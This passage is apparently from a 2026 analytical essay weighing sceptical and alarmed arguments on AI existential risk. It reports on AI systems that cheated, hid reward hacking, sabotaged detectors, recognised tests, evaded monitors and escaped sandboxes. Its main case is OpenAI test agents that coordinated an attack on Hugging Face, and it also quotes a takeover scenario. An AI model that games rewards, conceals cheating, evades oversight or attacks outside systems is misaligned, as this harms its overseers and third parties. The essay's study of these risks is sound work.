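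He then goes through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two men joined a wider argument over whether larger models would overcome the failures of GPT-3, which could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander expected that they would, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models then could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. By autumn 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

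These results are strong evidence against using a particular model's failures to predict what its successors could not do. They are weaker evidence about what intelligence is, because someone could have expected all of these advances and still thought of intelligence as a collection of separate skills.

Alexander answers this too, by pointing to psychologists' finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He thinks AI shows one as well, because the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

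The comparison with *g* has a weakness, because later models usually have more data and computing power, which could improve many separate skills at once without a single underlying ability. This matters less than it seems to for the question of danger, because a company that improves strategy, persuasion, programming and scientific reasoning together will end up with a machine that is good at all of them, whether or not those skills have a common cause.

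Pinker's point about experiment is stronger. The Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann proof don't test it, because mathematical proofs don't require experiments. A popular example on the other side, the board game Go, has the same problem. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, to argue that AI does not stop at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. That is good evidence against a ceiling at human ability. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself in a few days, whereas nobody can run an epidemic or a war millions of times to see what works.

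Extra intelligence also helps more in some activities than in others. The commentator Richard Hanania argues that its returns diminish. A child who knows the right moves in noughts and crosses will draw with any supercomputer, while in Go extra intelligence keeps helping far beyond the level of the best human player. Taking over a country is presumably somewhere between the two, but nobody has a good way of measuring where.

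The need for experiments would therefore slow a superintelligent machine down. The machine might still run many experiments at once, design better ones, or learn more from existing data. Pinker has given a good reason to doubt that a machine could gain total power over a weekend just by thinking, but he has not shown that one couldn't gain it over several years. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, similarly concludes that the best sceptical arguments he knows suggest slower and more uneven progress than the believers expect, but not progress in a different direction.

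Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their letters might suggest. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards them points in the novelist's voice, lists their shared views that AI is dangerous, that it needs regulation, and that it should not be banned.

### Unreliable models and the year 2030

Marcus has argued for years that language models do well on familiar problems and fail unpredictably on slightly unusual ones. The trophies were his example. His individual examples tend to go out of date, and his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* now looks badly timed. His general complaint has held up better. According to Williams, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every three or four months since 2024, but that measure counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time, which would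 be too unreliable for a job such as accounting.

Reliability matters a great deal for a takeover because many steps would have to go right. If a plan has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole plan works about 36% of the time. At 99% per step it works about 82% of the time, and at 99.9% about 98%. This supports Marcus as long as errors are common, but it also means that a modest improvement in each step can quickly make a long plan workable. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can do better than these figures, though a plan that depends on secrecy may not allow a second attempt.

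Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said on television in September 2026 that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that viewers need not worry about that scenario. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon. Superintelligence does not exist yet, though he presumes it will one day. He argues that even if machines had both the motive and superintelligence, people who predict extinction would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. Marcus says he has never seen any of them do so with sophistication, and he complains that they know nothing about how war works.

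Marcus has a much stronger argument about the date. For AI to cause extinction by 2030, developers would have to build superintelligence, lose control of it and fail to regain it, and the machine would have to acquire the means of killing eight billion people, all in about four years. Each step might be possible, but the schedule is extremely tight. Showing that 2030 is too early doesn't rule out extinction by 2036 or 2050, though, and not everyone he is arguing with is committed to the 2030 date. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who publicly backed Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

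Marcus is also less dismissive than his headline. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he says Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but gives a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of the thinking inside the two companies.

### How fast could AI improve itself?

Several of the most alarming timelines depend on an intelligence explosion. Thorstad attacks this premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered mostly suggestive arguments. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow down. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, a few slow steps can hold up a whole process, and chips and electricity run into physical limits. Large increases in computing power have also often produced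 only modest, steady gains in performance.

In the best-known study of the question, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a weaker obstacle to an intelligence explosion than it sounds, because the increase took place over roughly 20 doublings, so each needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. The human workforce could not double every time chip density did, but a workforce of AI systems might, because developers can copy the systems and better chips let them run more copies.

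If every doubling also doubles the amount of research, the next doubling needs 1.15 times the work but has twice the workforce, so it takes about 58% as long. A doubling that took 24 months would be followed by one that took 14 and another that took 8. If each doubling instead needed three times as much work as the last, the times would lengthen from 24 months to 36 and then 54. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the work, and nobody knows if it does for AI research as a whole. The chip figures show that ideas can get harder to find, but they don't rule out acceleration.

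Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose AI instantly does 90% of the work of building its successor, but the other 10%, perhaps waiting for experiments or new chips, takes as long as before. The whole process becomes only ten times faster, however clever the AI is. If the slow part is half the work, the process becomes only twice as fast.

A tenfold increase would still be frightening, since it would fit ten years of progress into one. There are signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Williams cites an assessment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. A doubled rate is far from an explosion, and it could level off. Thorstad's case against unlimited acceleration is still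 good, but METR's finding is evidence against the stronger claim that AI would not speed up AI research at all.

### Slow adoption and ordinary control

Even very rapid progress in the laboratory might change the world slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption usually takes longest. Factories got little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

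Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. One American company sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Failures like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious about the next tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power. A system may be excellent at planning and still have no authority to spend money or launch anything. People can limit its access to what a job requires, monitor and audit it, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers and security teams already do with other technology. Before anyone put a system in charge of something important, it would have had to work reliably in many less important jobs. A system that treated "make paperclips" as an instruction to consume the planet would presumably have failed in those earlier jobs.

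Narayanan and Kapoor's position is perhaps the most useful of the sceptical ones, because it describes how people would keep control instead of merely predicting that they will. It also doesn't assume that AI will remain unintelligent. They expect much future work to consist of supervising AI.

As LeCun says, better sandboxes would probably have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and sandboxes are the kind of ordinary control that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But the attack also exposes a gap in their case, because nobody had adopted those agents yet. Their developer was still testing them when they attacked another company's computers. Hospitals' and banks' caution about adopting AI doesn't protect against a system that escapes the laboratory.

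AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin, are another exception to slow adoption. They know the technology well, can start using a new model the day it exists, and don't need a regulator to approve each use.

A system preparing for what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would also have a good record in minor jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people can limit its access whatever its intentions. But competition creates pressure to loosen those limits. Ordinary institutions can probably keep AI under control as long as they insist on using their powers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will keep doing so. Aviation regulators have mostly held firm for decades, but bank regulators before 2008 did not.

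### Could a machine kill everyone?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* appeared soon after hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. Its four authors, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, all work on AI or neuroscience, and three belong to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then ask what it would physically have to do to exterminate humanity.

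Richards and colleagues point out that, contrary to a common assumption, less intelligent species can drive more intelligent ones to extinction. Plants helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, and killed off many animals that were presumably more intelligent than they were. One species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or ruining its environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI can do none of these on its own as things stand. It doesn't compete with people for energy and chips, because people supply them. It has no bodies to hunt with, and it can't ruin the environment by itself, because people decide how many data centres to build.

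A superintelligent machine would therefore need humans much as humans need plants that make oxygen, and would have a reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues think this is a long way off, partly because robots improve much more slowly than software. LeCun said in Seoul that robots still need an entirely new kind of AI before they can handle actions they were not trained for, which suggests that robots had not caught up by October 2026.

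Richards and colleagues also describe each step towards a fully automated economy as a checkpoint, where people could see the danger growing and intervene. In case the machine tried to persuade people to build what it needed, the researchers suggest defences like those against phishing emails, such as training people to spot manipulation and developing software to detect it.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander wrote with colleagues at the AI Futures Project in 2025, gives the direct answer that the machine waits, though many readers will find this far-fetched. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his long rejoinder to Alexander, quotes the ending with open disbelief. In that ending, the AI has already cured most diseases and ended poverty, and people think they have solved alignment. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030,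 when people have become an obstacle, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through the major cities, then activates them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

The timetable is extreme, but the order of events matters more. If the AI needs people until it has its own factories, it has no reason to attack before then and strong reason to be helpful. The checkpoints would come while AI was making people richer and healthier. In Robbins's account, Pinker treats the machine's reliance on human chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. The safeguard exists today, but it would weaken gradually, and the people who needed to notice might be the ones profiting from AI.

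The physical argument has two other limits. First, it concerns extinction, not disempowerment. A machine that needed human miners and electricians would have reason to keep them alive, but also to keep them obedient. Its dependence would give the workers some bargaining power, but rulers have for centuries oppressed subjects they depended on. Second, the Devonian plants changed the conditions that other species lived in without any intelligence or hostile intent, which if anything weakens the case that extinction requires a war.

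Richards and colleagues do not claim that extinction is impossible. They think a flawed, stupid AI in charge of nuclear weapons is more likely to cause mass death than a brilliant one, and they would want to sound the alarm if governments started building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. They make a strong case that a machine that exists only in data centres is unlikely to exterminate humanity suddenly, but that case weakens as people automate more mines, factories and weapons.

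### What the two sides really disagree about

Much of the public quarrel is about paperclips and dates, and a person could give up both without changing sides. Three disagreements would remain.

One question is whether capable systems will have stable goals of their own. Bensinger and colleagues think it very likely that a superintelligent system would be goal-directed and would pursue the wrong goals. Developers do reward persistence when they train agents to finish long tasks, but an agent that persists at an assigned task may have no aim that outlasts it. Arnold, summing up Crane's position, points out that one model may be answering hundreds of thousands of people at once, which makes it hard to see how it could have a single point of view. That may be a good argument about minds, but it is less convincing about goals, because a company can pursue profit for a century without a single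 point of view. Better evidence would come from giving many copies of a model unrelated instructions and seeing whether they all steered towards the same result that nobody had asked for.

This disagreement matters much less for misuse, where people supply the bad goal, or for gradual handover, where the machines may never disobey anyone.

The second disagreement is about how quickly AI's abilities would give it power. *AI 2027* describes machines going from writing software to running the economy within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, because institutions adopt technology slowly and can refuse to give it authority. Benchmark scores cannot settle the question, and it would be more useful to know how much money, infrastructure and weaponry people let AI control without approving each decision, and whether anyone who handed over such control has managed to take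 it back.

The third is whether AI's errors will be small enough for people to correct. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. Aviation became safe partly because a crash kills a limited number of people, so investigators can find the cause and engineers can fix other aircraft. That method works for AI if the serious failures resemble smaller ones that come first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no smaller failure would prepare people for the worst one. The Hugging Face attack is compatible with both views. People stopped it and could learn from it, but the agents involved were nowhere near capable of taking over the world.

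## What do the behaviour and progress of current systems show?

For most of its history, the loss-of-control argument rested on thought experiments and small systems, like the agent with a bucket over its head. In the past few years, researchers have tested parts of it on frontier models. Much of the new evidence concerns cheating, because cheating is easy to count. Cheating in a test bears directly on the premise that training does not reliably instil the goals developers intend, though it is far less extreme than taking over the world.

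### Controlled tests

The best-known experiments give a model a reason to turn against its developers. In one, the testing organisation Apollo Research gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models then came across information suggesting that their developers wanted something different, and learned that they could take an unethical step such as disabling an oversight mechanism, which they sometimes did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language, points out that the instructions were unambiguous. The objection is fair, because a model that obeys an order to pursue a goal at all costs has not revealed a goal of its own, though it is still worrying that it would disable oversight when following orders.

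Other tests do not depend on such instructions. METR, the independent evaluator, catalogued reward hacking that it found in its ordinary evaluations of what models could do. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models cheated even though their written reasoning showed they recognised that users did not want this.

Misbehaviour can also spread from one activity to another. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers told models how to cheat, then let them learn to do it in coding environments that the company had actually used for training. When the researchers asked the main model to write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials. Standard safety training made these models behave well in conversation, but they remained misaligned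 when they worked as agents. The experiment is partly contrived because the researchers told the models how to cheat, but nobody suggested the sabotage.

The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions, each tested in 60 episodes. Every episode contained a conflict in the test that an honest model could report. The models cheated in 64.4% of all episodes, including 64.7% of those without any pressure and 61.4% of those with a threat of shutdown. If these models gave much weight to staying in operation, the threat should have clearly changed how often they cheated. But they may not have taken the threat seriously, or may not have seen cheating as a way to avoid shutdown.

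Good average behaviour may not be enough when AI agents share their discoveries and a few bad ones can act quickly. In the newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an accident at Google DeepMind, which had set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems and explicitly forbidden cheating. After the group had solved 37 problems properly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the other 34. Nine agents exploited the flaw, and five more hesitated and then joined in. Another 24 refused and protested, in one case by going on strike, and the remaining 62 never noticed. Most of the agents that knew about the flaw were honest, but the others still cheated on every remaining problem.

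### Newer models cheat less

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on five of them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most would not admit to cheating when asked. But the rates in *Criminal Career Patterns* changed a great deal over the year, usually for the better.

| Earlier model | Episodes with cheating | Later model | Episodes with cheating |
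|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | 80% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 100% | GPT-6 Sol (September) | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus (April) | 46.7% | Qwen3.8 Max (September) | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (April) | 83.3% | Kimi K3 (July) | 95% |

The Claude figures are the best evidence here that developers can correct this kind of fault quickly. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 1.7% of episodes in July, and the three Claude models released in September and October did not cheat at all and nearly always disclosed the conflict. Zero in 60 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, which would mean a lot of cheating across millions of tasks, but even that would be a large improvement on 80%. This improvement counts against the idea that more capable models inevitably cheat more.

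Safeguards against misuse have improved as well. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past every system they tested.

### Models that suspect a test

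These results are reassuring only if the models would behave the same way outside a test. In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it.

A badly misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognises a test and misbehave half the time when it doesn't. If it recognised only 10% of tests, it would behave well in 55% of all tests. The chance of ten clean results in a row would be about 1 in 400, so getting them would be strong evidence that the model was not like this. If it recognised 96% of tests, it would behave well in 98% of all tests and produce ten clean results in a row about four times in five, so a tester would learn very little from them.

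Mythos 5.2 is not necessarily such a model. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and an honest model might consider the question and then behave exactly as it would have anyway. Testers need to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic has measured part of this by having an investigator examine the network's internal states and a judge score whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The score met the threshold in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company barely estimates how far the awareness changed what the model did, or in which direction.

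Testers can partly remedy this with more realistic simulations. UK AISI built one of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models in it raised the possibility of being tested substantially less often. This helps only as long as testers improve their simulations faster than models get better at recognising them.

Developers also use monitors, which are often other AI models, to watch what an agent does. In AISI's December findings, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted from the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without alerting a monitor that could see only its actions, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring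 useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. In July 2026 UK AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

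*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise to test the defence that the model thought everyone involved was simulated. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Whatever produced this reasoning, it worked as an excuse, and the next model that mistakes the real world for a test could do serious damage.

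Newer Claude models behaved better when the researchers repeated the exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The zeros in the table above may also reflect either one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

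The most important evidence of 2026 came by accident, from an attack by AI agents during testing at OpenAI. In July the company was running several models through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it did not apply all the safeguards used in its public products. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack were copies of a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

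*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

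The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about an automatic scorer. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

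The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some sacrificed their own chance of success to get information for the others. A minority refused to take part, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical". About 7% of the transcripts contain records that agents had falsified, though only in small and fairly obvious experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

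This comes close to the test of stable goals suggested in the previous section, in which many copies of a model with unrelated instructions all steer towards a result that nobody asked for. Hundreds of agents with different tasks did converge on one unauthorised project. But they could communicate and were all trying to pass the same benchmark, so a shared interest in cheating explains their cooperation without a deeper common goal.

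The investigation has limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential material, though the investigators took no payment and report no important unexplained redactions. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had deceived them.

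OpenAI's record is alarming in a more ordinary way. Staff had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but it had not been running monitors on these tests. It also found that agents tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the software and instructions used for its public chatbot. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after studying this attack in detail, and the next attack may be different.

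In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra explains that she had expected to find that a few agents had got out. Compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident now feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so her remark is best read as a report of how surprised a well-informed person was. She fears that a group of agents will next try to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company.

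The attack had a precedent in May and June 2026, when agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over an obscure German wiki during a task that involved looking things up online. OpenAI had not meant them to be able to post anything. Clark reports that they left 18,000 posts, in which they asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Some made edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. OpenAI found out, and the activity collapsed a day later, but the public heard about it only when outside researchers published their findings in September. Anthropic has had four milder incidents, in which its models attacked real systems after a testing partner told them they were in a simulation and connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

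### Bad training or bad engineering?

LeCun thinks the Hugging Face agents did what people had asked them to do in badly built sandboxes. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, took a similar view in Scientific American: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She blames OpenAI for neglecting "very basic engineering practices", and argues that talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

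Khlaaf is right that better engineering could have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI is responsible for it. But it isn't accurate to say that the agents did as they were asked. They were instructed to use only one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. They discussed this restriction at length and went to great trouble to get around it. In a very large-scale case of reward hacking, they pursued the passing score that their training had rewarded instead of following their instructions.

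In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, an article for the technology site Techdirt, Moody (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the important issues. The word does suggest a rebellion, which did not happen. Dropping it would make the discussion clearer, but it would not make the agents safer. Moody himself finds it hard to describe the agents' pressure on each other without human terms, and he takes the researchers' alarm seriously.

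In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (11 September 2026), Bengio tries to explain the behaviour without assuming that the systems have feelings or human intentions. He says they "seek" things in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight. A model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and after trial-and-error training it acts as if the rewards were still coming. Agents with overlapping goals coordinate because communicating helps all of them. More capable systems are better at finding ways to reach their goals, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change their training methods.

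He has also warned that attempts to correct misalignment could select for cheating that nobody detects. For example, in an experiment Hochberg describes, Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the first model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to.

Hochberg's mathematical model makes the conditions precise. Suppose a completed task earns a reward of 1. Cheating costs the agent k, and hiding it costs a further c. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and hidden cheating with a lower probability d_K, and the developer withholds the reward from any cheating that the monitor catches. The average payoffs are then

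open cheating = 1 − d_O − k

hidden cheating = 1 − d_K − c − k

A system does better by hiding its cheating than by cheating openly whenever the penalty it avoids (d_O − d_K) is greater than what it loses by hiding (c).

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and k and c are both 0.05. Open cheating then has a payoff of 0.05, and hidden cheating has a payoff of 0.60. If the effort of honest work reduces its payoff by 0.3, honest work still yields 0.70 on a task the agent can solve, so the penalty makes the agent honest there. On an impossible task, honest work yields nothing, and the agent hides its cheating. An agent that is unsure whether a task is possible will also hide its cheating if it puts the chance that the task is impossible above about 14%. The developer sees far fewer alarms and may conclude that the problem has gone away. To stop hidden cheating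 on impossible tasks with a penalty alone, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it.

The model points to two remedies, though it is very simple and its agent has learned all the payoffs perfectly. Developers can repair the flaw so that cheating earns no reward even if nobody notices, or they can reward an agent for reporting honestly that a task is impossible. OpenAI has begun to reward such reports. It also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag behaviour during training, to avoid teaching models to hide it.

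There is some evidence that such selection helped cause the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. This supports the main part of Bengio's explanation, but not the part about concealment. The agents discussed their tampering openly in their reasoning, and Hochberg himself says the incident does not establish that training had selected for hiding.

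LeCun and Bengio are therefore largely answering different questions. The agents got out because their sandboxes were bad, but they tried to get out because of their training. Better sandboxes would be enough if they kept improving faster than the agents' ability to escape them, but AISI's monitoring results suggest that nobody should count on that.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The incidents say nothing about recursive self-improvement, and on that the evidence from different companies conflicts.

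The strongest evidence of acceleration is the METR assessment mentioned earlier, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. METR had access to internal data, but its estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear measure of success. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help others accelerate, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case.

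Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's most senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed in those few weeks, or he may have used the phrase more loosely than the report did. A measured result deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but the contradiction makes it hard to cite DeepMind confidently for either side.

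Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so the comparison is only weak evidence of their ability to invent one.

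These findings conflict less than they seem to, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time on programming and experiments without being able to come up with the best ideas. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks implies that such help would speed up progress only up to a limit. METR's doubling could be an early stage of an explosion, or it could be most of the gain that this kind of help can provide. To find out which, evaluators would have to see whether the rate doubles again and whether models start to close the gap that Epoch AI measured.

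### Which premises have gained support

The premise that AI can exceed human ability has gained a lot of support from progress in mathematics and programming. The claim that it might do so very quickly in nearly every field has gained some support, but Epoch AI's result and DeepMind's report are good reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that training does not reliably instil the goals developers intend. Models from every major developer have cheated despite instructions not to, often while recognising that they were cheating. Sceptics can no longer say that this happens only in contrived experiments. Newer models cheat less often, which suggests that the fault may be correctable, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on whether they also cheat less when they do not suspect a test.

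Instrumental convergence has gained partial support. The Hugging Face agents collected passwords, access and information because these would be useful for many purposes, much as the theory predicts. However, the threat of shutdown had almost no effect on cheating. These results can hardly confirm or refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible, but they do suggest that a skilled model will not necessarily behave well.

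The evidence on the effects of competition is mixed. OpenAI ran powerful agents without using monitors it already had, the kind of corner-cutting the argument predicts. But after the attack, it paused training on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost.

No one has tested the claim that a misaligned system could permanently defeat people's attempts to correct it. OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing, but it could stop them once it did. Nor has anyone shown that training produces systems misaligned enough to seek permanent freedom from correction. The agents at Hugging Face, on the German wiki and in AISI's exercise did damage or risked it, but all were trying to do better at a task that people had set.

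## How likely do experts think catastrophe is, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Nobody has seen an AI system permanently defeat people's attempts to correct it, so every published probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is a judgement, not a frequency counted from past cases. Researchers have collected thousands of these judgements, which range from 0% to above 99%. The typical answer depends heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they word the question.

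### What AI researchers answered

The figure newspapers quote most often, a 5% chance of catastrophe, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, the researchers emailed about 18,500 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

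Respondents who got a question about extinction were asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each saw one of three versions, which differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause in the question | Time limit | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
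| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%. Using the mean instead of the median triples the result. A reader who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, but one who thinks the people who answered 70% were careless should prefer the median.

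The second row of the table shows an inconsistency. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random and had found the same gap in 2022, so a difference between the groups probably doesn't explain it. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine.

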